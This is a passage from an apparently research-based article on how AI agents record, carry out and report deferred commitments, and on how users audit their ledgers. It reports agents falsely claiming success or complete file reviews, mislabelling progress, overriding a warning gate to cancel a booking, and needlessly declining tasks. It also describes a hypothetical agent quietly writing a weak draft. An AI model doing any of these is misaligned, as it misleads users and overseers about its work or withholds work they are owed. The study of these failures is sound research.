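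When the model repeated a step, it usually didn't mention that the step was already done. It checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead, without checking whether the user was still owed the step. Zhang and colleagues call this the fresh-order hazard. The model seems to have relied mainly on its own earlier booking line to tell that a step was finished, which would explain why removing that line did so much damage.

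The smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, in contrast, often wrote that the step was done and that it would not book new work, then added a booking line anyway. When it had to call a tool instead, it repeated the step in only 2% of replies, so its low scores in the main test are partly due to the format.

### The agent's own ledger

In another version, Qwen3-235B kept its own ledger by writing a status line whenever something changed. The software showed it the ledger on every turn, and nobody checked the entries. The model completed 70% of 10-step projects and 79% of 15-step projects without error, compared with 55% and 59% when it had the accurate checklist.

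Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a status influences a model's behaviour more strongly than reading it. Their results with memory systems are consistent with this. Adding similar past exchanges word for word, including the agent's own booking lines, raised success with the transcript from 38% to 67% on ten-step projects. Adding summaries of the same history from Mem0, a memory system, raised it only to 43%. (When either kind of memory replaced the full transcript, the agent failed all 128 projects.)

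But this explanation is still a hypothesis. Having to update a ledger may make a model think about each step's status, whoever wrote the earlier entries. One could test this by giving an agent a ledger written by another copy of the model. The advantage of the agent's own ledger over the checklist also nearly disappears under the more lenient scoring (81% versus 79% on ten-step projects). On those projects, agents repeated a finished step 26 times when the user mentioned it, and in 24 of those cases the agent's own ledger marked the step as done.

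Another practical reason for caution is that every cancellation in these projects was valid, so the agent only had to copy it down. When Wei and colleagues let agents keep ledgers in an office chat, the agents often recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them.

### Where a gate fails

A gate refuses actions according to the recorded status, so a wrong status can make it block work the agent still has to do. Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the status of 15-step projects. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, and to 6% with an average of 6.5. A step wrongly marked as done was especially harmful. The agent failed in all 12 projects where this was the only error. Usually the gate had nothing to refuse, because the agent obeyed the instruction not to do the step.

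Recalculating the status from the stored receipts would have restored the correct decision in 409 of these 417 cases, according to an analysis of the logs. This is another reason to keep an append-only log.

The software must also match each message to the step it refers to. When another model reworded the users' requests, this matching remained about 98% accurate, but the gate's success fell from 100% to 78% on 15-step projects. Success with instructions alone fell from 92% to 58%. When the software misread phrases such as "the major equipment acquisition", it reported the step as finished or blocked, and the agent left it undone. Agents with only the transcript or the checklist did about as well as before, because they read the user's words directly. A gate should therefore show which task it has matched to the request and ask the user when the match is unclear.

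Refusals can also mislead the user. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate refused 86 bookings on 15-step projects, and in 70 of these cases the agent's reply read as if it had done the work. The software reported each refusal to the agent only on the next turn, after the user had seen the reply. When the software reported refusals immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, none of the replies after 89 refusals read as if the work was done, and success didn't fall.

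Blocking an action doesn't necessarily stop a model from trying it again. In *DeLoop* (2026), software refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, but Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the block. Training the model to choose a different action reduced this to 14%.

A gate helps most when an agent often attempts actions that a clear rule forbids. On an airline customer-service test, a gate based on the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted forbidden changes. Zhang and colleagues also tried warnings that Qwen3-235B could override by repeating the action, and it overrode 8 of 30. In one case, it cancelled a booking as a "goodwill gesture" because a colleague had supposedly given the customer an assurance.

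Gates did worse on PM-Bench, the simulated week of deferred tasks. Finished tasks disappear from its menu, so the agent can't repeat them. The hard part is recognising from a description of events that a task has become due. Qwen3-235B scored 77% when shown the record and 70% to 72% with the gates. Qwen3.6-35B scored 72% with the record, 63% with the transcript alone, and 55% with a gate that refused any task the software didn't judge to be due. That gate refused about 22 actions per run, including 17 that the agent should have carried out.

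## Why do agents abandon tasks that are still open?

A gate that relies on wrong information can stop an agent from doing a task it still owes, but agents also abandon open tasks when nothing blocks them. Suppose Ana asks an agent to send Ben the guest list when registration closes. Registration closes and Ben never gets the list, although Ana still wants him to have it. The agent may have promised to send the list with no way to find out that registration had closed. It may have had the request on record but failed to notice that registration had closed. Or it may have told Ana that it had sent the list when it hadn't.

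Zhao and Wu define which actions are due at a given moment, and their definition helps to separate these cases. Let P be the store of commitments, each with a trigger φ, an action α and a status σ, and let V be the evidence the agent has so far. The actions due are:

D = {α : (φ, α, σ) ∈ P, σ = pending, V ⊨ φ}

The last condition means that the evidence shows the trigger has occurred. An open task is missing from D if P has no entry for it, which can happen after compaction, if V contains no sign of the trigger, or if the agent has wrongly changed σ, for example because it believed a bystander's cancellation. An agent can also fail to take an action that is in D.

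### Promises the agent can't keep

Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if no sequence of actions open to the agent would carry it out at the right time. They give three reasons why this can happen:

- The agent lacks the tool, as when it says "I'll email you the summary" but can't send email.
- The agent won't be running at the time, as with "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot with no scheduler.
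- Somebody else would have to act, as with "A colleague will call you back" from an agent that can't contact any colleagues.

The same requests were run in five set-ups to see which tools make a difference. One had no tools, and another had only basics such as a clock and a calculator. Each of the other three added one thing to the basics: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff.

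A short paragraph describing what the agent could do nearly halved the smaller models' failures when they had no way to act, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. With a scheduler, they could have kept the promise but didn't call the tool. A firmer instruction to call the tool or say no removed most failures, but it also caused the most refusals of requests the models could have met. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones removed more failures with fewer needless refusals.

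GPT-6.1 Sol achieved its low failure rate mostly by declining or asking questions rather than using its tools. That is honest, and Ana would at least know to set her own reminder. But an agent that declines a job it could have scheduled is still not much help.

A promise that the agent could keep may also never reach the ledger, if the model that writes the entries overlooks it.

### A week of deferred tasks

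PM-Bench, the simulated week of deferred tasks, tests what an agent does when it has received a request and could carry it out. Liu and Gabriel checked that a perfect player could complete every task on time. The menu lists the active tasks among decoys, so the agent has to work out which tasks are due but doesn't have to recall their wording.

Some cues appear in the story, such as breakfast for the task "Take antibiotic at breakfast". The agent finds others only by checking the clock or one of ten other sources, such as email, a bank balance or an appointment portal where a form has been posted.

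The table shows the F1 score (which counts both missed and wrong actions) for each of the eight set-ups, averaged over eight models. The last column gives the total number of times the eight agents checked a hidden source.

| Set-up | What it adds | F1 (%) | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nothing | 60.0 | 106 |
| To-do list | A running list that the agent rewrites at each step | 62.8 | 118 |
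| Optional reminders | The agent may switch on regular reminders to look for news | 65.1 | 130 |
| Hourly reminders | The software sends them automatically | 56.6 | 172 |
| Half-hourly reminders | The same, twice as often | 57.8 | 203 |
| Coordinator | Three helper agents suggest what to check, and a coordinator decides what to do | 45.2 | 1,661 |
| Majority vote | The same evidence, but more than half of the helpers must propose an action | 37.2 | 1,661 |
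| Unanimous vote | The same evidence, but all the helpers must propose it | 35.3 | 1,661 |

Liu and Gabriel attribute the best score, 65.1%, to a GPT-5.4 agent in their abstract, but their detailed results show that it is the average for all eight models with optional reminders. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up. Later papers compare their own systems, each running on one model, with the 65.1% average, which overstates the improvement.

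Without help, the agents rarely checked for cues to act, making about 13 checks each in 80 steps. They carried out 46% of the tasks that required checking the clock, and none of those whose cue appeared only in the email, bank balance, waiting list or shipment status. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked the library's notices.

Checking more often wasn't enough to get the tasks done. The coordinator set-up made about 16 times as many checks, but it completed only 5% of the tasks with hidden cues other than the time, and 45% of those with visible cues. When the same evidence was put to a majority vote, the agents detected more of the hidden cues but took 655 wrong actions.

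Tasks carried over from an earlier day were also hard, and no set-up completed more than half of them. In one example, GPT-5.4 took the actions the current scene required but omitted one it had learned about on a previous day. The to-do list made these tasks slightly harder, perhaps because the instructions limited the list to five items and told the agent to keep the most urgent. The week has about twelve tasks a day, so a task for Thursday would be an obvious one to delete on Tuesday.

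### Why a search may not find the request

An agent that searches a large memory whenever something happens can still miss an open request, because the event that should trigger the task may have little in common with the request. For example, a search based on the notice "the form is no longer accepting responses" may miss a request about Ben and a guest list, since the notice doesn't include Ben's name or the words "guest list".

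*TriggerBench* (2026) tests this by giving a model a constraint, then some unrelated conversation, then an event that makes the constraint matter. In control versions, the constraint no longer applies and the model should not mention it. According to Zhao and Wu, models recalled the constraints almost perfectly when asked but did far worse at raising them unprompted. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) reports that a standard search-based memory reached only 51.62% accuracy because the triggers shared few words and little meaning with the constraints.

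The gap between those two abilities is good evidence that the models still had the information but didn't identify it as relevant.

### Keeping the pending tasks in view

Zhao and Wu's Prospective Intention Store doesn't wait for a search to find the request. At each step:

1. A model reads the latest events and adds any new commitments to the store.
2. The model applies changes and cancellations to existing entries.
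3. Ordinary code selects the pending entries that could be due, for example by comparing times.
4. The model may check the hidden sources that those entries depend on.
5. The model chooses the actions that are due, and the code marks them as done.

In step 3, the code keeps an entry in view if the agent hasn't yet checked the source that the entry depends on. An entry about an appointment portal therefore also serves as a reminder to open the portal.

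The store helped with the benchmark's seven tasks from earlier days. DeepSeek-Chat missed four of them without the store and none with it. Gemma-E2B, the phone-sized model, went from six misses to two, and Qwen3-8B from seven to four. DeepSeek-Chat's overall F1 of 82.9% is above every published score for a single model, but GPT-5.4 had reached 79.1% with only optional reminders. The store also slowed DeepSeek-Chat, which took 16 minutes to complete the week with it, compared with just over one minute without it.

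Zhao and Wu also found that six general-purpose memory systems all lowered DeepSeek-Chat's F1, from 67.7% to between 46.5% and 58.3%. But when Bei and colleagues ran six such systems on the same benchmark with three other models, every system raised F1. The two studies shared some systems, although Zhao and Wu used simplified versions of two. It is too early to conclude that general-purpose memory makes agents worse at deferred tasks.

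Bei and colleagues' system, Pro-Memory, distinguishes between intentions that are pending, those that are ready and those that the agent has issued, meaning it has sent out the action. When a new event might affect an intention, the system rereads the original messages and decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. It can't treat the new event itself as proof that the user wanted the action.

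With Pro-Memory, the share of tasks missed fell from 57% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 58% to 37% for GPT-4o. The researchers then disabled parts of the system. When it discarded the pending intentions at every new event, F1 fell by only about two points for the two Claude models. When it used the most recent messages instead of the ones linked to each intention, Claude Haiku's F1 fell by 8.5 points and its false alarms more than doubled.

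This suggests that the evidence to judge whether a task is due matters more than the list. However, the tasks still appeared in the model's own context and in the benchmark's menu, so removing the list did not remove every reminder of them. Ana's agent would have no such menu on the day registration closes.

Pro-Memory can also lose a task that it detects in time. It removes a one-off intention once the agent has issued the action, but Bei and colleagues point out that issuing the action doesn't show that the user's goal has been achieved. If the email with the guest list bounces, Pro-Memory has already removed the intention.

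### Attaching a condition to a memory

Software can also take over the job of deciding when to bring up a memory. Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*, describe such a scheduler, MemSidecar. In one of its two modes, called Hooks, a model writes a small test when it stores a memory. A Hook is a triple:

h = (m, E, χ)

Here m is the stored item, E lists the kinds of event to watch for, and χ is a test of the current state and the agent's next action. If an event in E occurs and χ returns 1, the software gives m to the agent. For example, it can show the agent "run unit tests before deploying" just before a deployment, without the agent having to search for it. The other mode, Foresight, predicts at the start of a job what the agent will need and retrieves it in the background.

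The researchers tested Hooks and Foresight on 173 jobs in simulated personal apps, with GPT-5.4-mini as the main agent. Hooks passed 41.2% of the checkpoints and Foresight 44.3%, compared with 36.5% for the best of six other memory systems. With Mem0, the pass rate fell from 35.8% early in a job to 23.6% late in the job, while with Hooks it fell by less than one percentage point. When the researchers made Mem0 and the best rival do extra searches when the information was needed, their scores rose by 5.8 and 2.6 points, so timing probably explains part of the advantage.

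These tests cover all kinds of remembered information, and promises are only a small part of it. Still, a Hook would suit the guest list, provided that the registration system sends the software an event when registration closes. A Hook also delivers its item only once in each job, so if the agent saw the reminder and went on with something else, the software wouldn't repeat it.

### Reporting success that didn't happen

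An agent can attempt a task, fail, and report that it succeeded. This may be the worst way to abandon a commitment, because Ana then has a reason to stop checking.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this false success occurs. Some of the data came from AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, where an agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database and separate tests inspect the apps to see what it did. Of 1,879 failed runs in which the agent wrote a status, it wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

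That figure is a share of failures, not of all tasks. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani used only two of the four available agent designs because the others recorded "success" regardless of the outcome, and he excluded runs that stopped without any status.

A second dataset covered 9,876 customer-service conversations with eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those, or 36% of the failures and about 6% of all conversations. The share of failures in which the model claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

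False success made up 3% of failures in telecom support, compared with 45% or more for airlines and shops. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result. Only the telecom tasks worked this way, so the difference may have another cause, but it makes sense that a false claim would seldom go unnoticed when the customer can test it.

Companies often use a second model to judge whether an agent has finished. Advani tested how well five judges, each with several prompts, separated false successes from real ones. The best AUROC was 0.64, meaning the judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one 64% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

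The judges seem to have relied on tone. They rated conversations with confident closing messages as more complete, whether or not the task was done, and were better at spotting a failure when the agent admitted it. On AppWorld, they saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, with no closing message, and the best score was 0.54. They tended to take a long, complicated list as a sign of success, although agents that falsely claimed success had often read data without changing anything.

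The transcripts still contained the evidence, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on conversations about tasks it hadn't seen, and a similar one scored 0.95 on the AppWorld calls. The judges were also fairly old models, and current ones may do better.

### Claiming to have read every file

In Advani's data, the agent had failed at something, but Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied tasks that the agent could have finished just by continuing.

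The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in the model's context window. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. A judge model then compared the agent's final report with the list of files it had seen.

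In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. The table shows what the agents reported in those incomplete runs, in percentages.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | Of these: admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25 | 2 | 74 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24 | 66 | 10 |
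| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 4 | 40 | 56 |
| All twelve models | 68 | 20 | 28 | 53 |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it hides the gap or claims a complete review. By this measure, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs produced misleading reports, depending on the model. Grok rarely made a false claim, but it usually didn't mention the files it had skipped, which would leave Ana with much the same impression.

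Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that something remained to be checked.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. The false claims were probably not slips by agents that had overlooked a file or two, because agents that had skipped almost everything would then have made fewer of them. Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents increased the number of files read, but agents that still didn't finish were no more honest in their reports.

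The researchers used only five review jobs, which they designed to be demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may not hold for other kinds of work.

### Reports along the way

A ledger may also depend on what the agent reports before it finishes. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked customer-service agents to end each message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They worked out the correct label by replaying the conversation and checking the state of the simulated system. That state was the same for the first two labels, so they accepted either.

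Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks usually omitted the task-stage label. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 supplied it and were right at least 87% of the time before they had acted and after they had finished, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. For the models that did worst at this middle stage, most wrong labels were for a stage the task had already passed, and 10% to 18% wrongly marked it complete.

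Some newer models had the opposite problem. After the researchers removed formatting that their software couldn't read, GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end, when it tended to report finished work as unfinished. That error is more likely to cause a repeated order than an abandoned one.

The researchers also wrote twelve scripted tasks, which let them change one part of a situation and hold the rest fixed. In one test, they removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The work was still just as incomplete, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models.

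The agents may have meant that their own part was over. If so, they treated a delegated task as discharged, but under the later version of Singh's theory, the ledger entry should stay open until the other system delivers. The test combined a missing tool with a reassignment, so it can't show which had the larger effect.

### Does the agent have the wrong status?

A better record helps only if a poor record is the problem. Poor records often seem to contribute to missed triggers, since the Prospective Intention Store and Pro-Memory both reduced misses without changing the underlying model.

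False reports are harder to explain by missing information, because in the file reviews the agent's own context contained a record of what it had opened. The agent might still not have used that record, just as a person can finish a long job without counting what they have done.

An agent can have the right status for a task and still not report it. Wang and colleagues gave agents the correct stage in their scripted tasks. For the six models whose reports were clearly worse before the end of a task than at the end, this could have closed at most about a sixth of the gap. Most failures in these tasks were missing labels or actions taken in place of a report, not wrong labels.

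In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately. They put 20 models in simulated houses and gave them jobs such as turning on a lamp. The agents saw only what was in front of them, weren't told whether an action had worked, and had to end with a report. Each run received two scores. W is 1 if the house ended up in the right state, and B is 1 if the agent also reported this correctly. The average W minus the average B is how often an agent did the job but failed to report it correctly.

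Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed the task about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. But Doubao also gave a correct report in 37.1% of runs, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL often went past the goal and ran out of steps without reporting anything. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often reported something false.

The errors are easier to understand here than in the file reviews, because these agents had to judge the result from pictures. When they were told whether their actions had worked, most completed more of the tasks, but only some gave better reports. Lack of evidence therefore explains only some of the errors.

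### When the agent won't do the work

An agent may also know that a task is open and due but be unwilling to do it properly. Suppose Ana asks her agent to write an advertisement for the event, and the agent thinks the claims she wants to include are misleading. It could deliberately write a weak draft and present it as its best work.

A better record wouldn't prevent an agent from abandoning a task it objects to, because the agent already knows the task is open. If the agent refused openly, which Winograd's diagram already allows, Ana could write the advertisement herself or find someone else to do it. If the agent hides its objection, the ledger shows only a task in progress and then a report of completion.

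This kind of unwillingness doesn't explain most of the failures on PM-Bench well. A model has no obvious reason to object to a library email, and the misses were concentrated where the cue was hidden. Unwillingness doesn't explain the file reviews well either. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to three of the five review jobs, apparently on security grounds, but it refused them openly.

Another explanation for the false claims, which Smyth and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is that training rewards the appearance of finished work. On a long, dull task, claiming to have done the work takes much less effort than doing it, and a grader that reads only the final report can't tell the difference. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its older model o3, and later trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, and 93.6% of their incomplete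 reviews were still misleading. An agent with this habit doesn't object to the task and would probably do it if someone checked.

### Telling the explanations apart

With any of these failures, an observer may see only that the guest list never arrived. The table gives a test for each explanation that changes one thing and keeps the rest of the situation the same.

| Explanation | What to change | What would support it |
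|---|---|---|
| The agent forgot the request | Put the request back in its context | The agent sends the list |
| It missed the trigger | Tell it that registration has closed, without mentioning the list | The agent sends the list |
| It misjudged the result | Show it that the email bounced | It corrects its report and tries again |
| It misreported what it knew | Ask a copy of the agent, just before the report, which emails it has sent | The copy answers correctly, but the original still reports success |
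| It was unwilling | Keep the work the same and change its stated purpose | The quality changes with the purpose |

Questioning a copy of the agent is better because a question can remind the original of its task. An agent's explanation after it has failed is much weaker evidence. The agent may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its behaviour, and one that was unwilling to do the task could say that it forgot.

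A single result can still mislead. Putting the request back in the context might prompt an agent to do a job it had been avoiding. Giving the task a new purpose can change how hard the work seems or what the agent thinks the user would accept, so the comparison needs many matched tasks. More than one explanation may hold in the same run. For example, if Ana asks an agent that missed the trigger about the list, it may falsely tell her that it sent it.

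## How can a user check what an agent owes and has done?

If the guest list never reaches Ben, Ana can look for the cause by comparing her agent's ledger with other records. She probably won't run experiments on the agent to find it. Comparing records may also uncover mistakes that haven't caused trouble yet.

### Four comparisons

An audit of the ledger needs four comparisons, because each finds an error that the others miss.

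| What to compare | Data needed | Error it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the conversation with ledger entries | The original messages, not a summary | A request with no entry |
| Closed entries with receipts | The supplier's order page, the sent-mail folder, the bank statement | False success |
| Cancellations with the people who made them | The original message, and a list of who had standing that day | A release by someone without standing |
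| Superseded entries with scheduled jobs and pending actions | The scheduler's list of jobs, unsent drafts, requests waiting at other services | An old task that can still run |

For the first comparison, someone has to read the messages, mark each request the agent accepted, and look for its entry. A model can suggest candidates, but Tang and colleagues' detector missed almost a third of the replies that contained a promise, so a person should also read some of the messages the model did not flag.

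To check what the agent has done, Ana should look up the order number on the supplier's website and confirm that the order is still active and is for 60 chairs. The agent's message "I've ordered the chairs" isn't enough evidence, because agents sometimes write as if they had completed actions that the software rejected.

The third depends on who had authority at the time. If Ana put a colleague in charge of the chairs on 5 March, the colleague could cancel them on 6 March but not on 4 March.

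For the fourth, suppose that on 2 March the agent had scheduled the order for 40 chairs to go out a week later. Ana's change to 60 superseded that entry, but unless somebody deletes the scheduled job, it will order 40 more chairs on 9 March. An auditor can catch this by checking that every scheduled job belongs to an open entry. The auditor can also check that every open entry for a deferred task has a scheduled job, which finds tasks that nothing will ever start.

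Software can do most of the last three comparisons if the entries have identifiers and links. The first takes more judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as a request.

### The agent writes the record it is judged by

An audit is of little use if all the evidence comes from the agent. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used a collection of 5,851 real sessions to compare coding agents' final reports with logs recorded by the surrounding software. On average, a report mentioned only 9.4% of the agent's actions.

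Any short report leaves out most of what happened, but some of these also made unsupported claims. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no push.

The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. For example, an agent that meant to get three quotes and stopped after one might write a report closer to the plan than to what it did. The measure is coarse, because a typical report contained only four claims and the researchers sorted all actions into six types.

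A second model isn't a reliable auditor either. Of 99 claims checked by both a model and a human coder, the model found support in the log for 67% and the human for 36%. Model judges have also done poorly at detecting false success.

Ana therefore needs evidence that her agent can't edit. The software's log of tool calls is better than the agent's report, although it may show only that the agent tried to order chairs. The supplier's record is better still, because it shows whether the supplier received the order.

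### Checking 60 entries out of 300

Suppose that after six months the ledger has 300 closed entries, and Ana has time to check 60 of them against outside records. She should pick the 60 at random herself, because the agent might choose entries with the best evidence.

Suppose she finds no errors. If a share p of the entries in a large ledger is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains no errors is (1 − p)<sup>60</sup>. For p = 5%, this is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.046. An error rate of 5% or more would therefore have given her a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The exact bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which the chance is 0.05:

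p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 0.049

A handy approximation is 3 divided by the sample size, which here gives 5%.

Ana can set a slightly tighter upper bound because she has checked a fifth of the ledger. If 14 of the 300 entries were wrong, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 4% of the time, so she can say with 95% confidence that at most 13 are wrong. To rule out three or more wrong entries with the same confidence, she would have to check 189 entries and find no errors. If she found one error among her 60, the large-ledger bound would rise from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

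This calculation treats a missed reminder and a missed payment as equally bad. Ana could check every payment and sample the rest. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error in her sample. If she noticed only 40% of them, the upper bound on the true error rate after a clean sample would be about 12% instead of 5%.

Ana cannot use the sample to find requests that the agent never recorded. If the agent failed to record 100 of her requests, none of them could be among the 60 entries, so her result would be the same as if it had recorded them all.

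To estimate how many requests are missing, she has to sample from the conversation. She could pick days at random, list the requests in those days' messages, and count how many have entries. Requests made on the same day may go missing together, for instance after one bad summary, so she learns less from 60 requests made over three days than from 60 spread over many days.

### Do people notice the errors?

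Several recent studies asked people to check an agent's work, although none of those below used a ledger of commitments.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks such as ordering a pizza. In one run, the log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but there were only two. In six runs of another task, the agent couldn't find a youth ticket price and made up an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

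In the second study, participants judged finished answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They recognised the fewest wrong answers with the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The third study compared the ordinary log with an improved checklist linked to the log.

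*HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that reopens the web pages an agent relied on and highlights the evidence. Participants checked eight answers, four of which were wrong, and could correct any of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave people a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the visible tests didn't catch.

| Study | People | How well they did | Average time |
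|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 | Recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with citations, 65% with the checklist | 427, 294 and 542 seconds |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | Judged 73% of all answers correctly with the ordinary log, 77% with the new interface | 233 and 221 seconds |
| *HANSEL* | 14 | Gave the right answer when the agent was wrong in 61% of cases with the ordinary display, 68% with the tool | 168 and 130 seconds, counting only tasks where they ended with the right answer |
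| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%) | 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect, 5.8 when they didn't |

The improved checklist and HANSEL saved some time and made people more confident, but neither clearly made them more accurate. Among people who had accepted a wrong answer, those using the improved checklist rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for those using the ordinary log. The groups were small, and in the second study each display had its own tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences.

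Confidence was also a poor guide in the coding study. In 34 of the 43 cases where people left a defect unfixed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who fixed the defect spent longer, but the repair took time, so the figures don't show that a longer check would have found the others. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed between found and missed defects, which suggests that software should ask users what they checked instead of whether they are sure.

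People's vigilance seems to fade quickly after an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

Users can oversee an agent before and during its work, as well as review the finished result. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned jobs with the agent and watched it work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied 48 people supervising agents on live websites. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer harmful or mistaken actions, but people using them weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared.

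A person and software may also catch different errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human member of a team caught between 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of its AI agents introduced. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. Similarly, software can match Ana's order numbers, leaving her time to judge whether the agent understood what she wanted.

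### Confirmations that nobody reads

If Ana had to confirm every change to the ledger, she would probably soon stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

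Tests with dangerous commands give stronger evidence. The software site Hyrax, summarising the data behind Anthropic's change, reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, but the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

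Approval prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do. A user who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever that script contains.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a tired reviewer too many questions can make a system less safe, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer. The number of questions should therefore have a limit. Their content matters too. Hyrax reports that the same users who approve almost every prompt reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because plans are infrequent and describe something the users care about. Ana might similarly read one weekly list of closed tasks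 more carefully than 30 separate pop-ups.

Her clicks are also weak evidence that she trusts the agent's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

### Four views of the ledger

Four short lists cover most of what an ordinary user needs, and she would rather read those than a log. The Coordinator's menus already offered something like the first two. Suppose Ana last looked at her ledger on 3 March and opens it again on 9 March.

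| View | What Ana sees |
|---|---|
| What is open? | Guest list for Ben: waiting for registration to close, and for your answer about whether he should still get it |
| What awaits my acceptance? | 60 chairs: you asked for a confirmed order for 60 in total. Here is the supplier's confirmation |
| What changed since I last looked? | 60 chairs replaced 40. The agent placed the order. Ben said he doesn't need the guest list, which is still open |
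| Why was this closed? | 40 chairs: replaced on 4 March, when you changed the number to 60. Here is your message |

The second view puts what Ana asked for beside the evidence, so she can compare them without searching. The third should list closures first, because a task the agent wrongly closed will have disappeared from the first view. Each reason for closing an entry should link to the original message, and Ana should be able to reply "that wasn't a cancellation".

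Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted an overview from which they could open the details. They also valued seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. If the agent assumed that the chairs should go to the main entrance, the detailed view should mention it. An item with no outside evidence should be marked "not verified" rather than given the same green tick as a confirmed one. In the third study, the interface could show a green tick for a requirement because the agent's log wrongly recorded it as met.

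Current products offer only part of this. Ding and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of several assistants and found that users can usually view and delete some memories. The products rarely show which sources a derived memory came from, or how to reverse an action it influenced.

### Noticing an abandoned task before the deadline

The first view can list a task as open even after the agent has stopped working on it. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi developed a way for a creditor to detect this from the debtor's actions, without relying on its reports (*Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, 2020).

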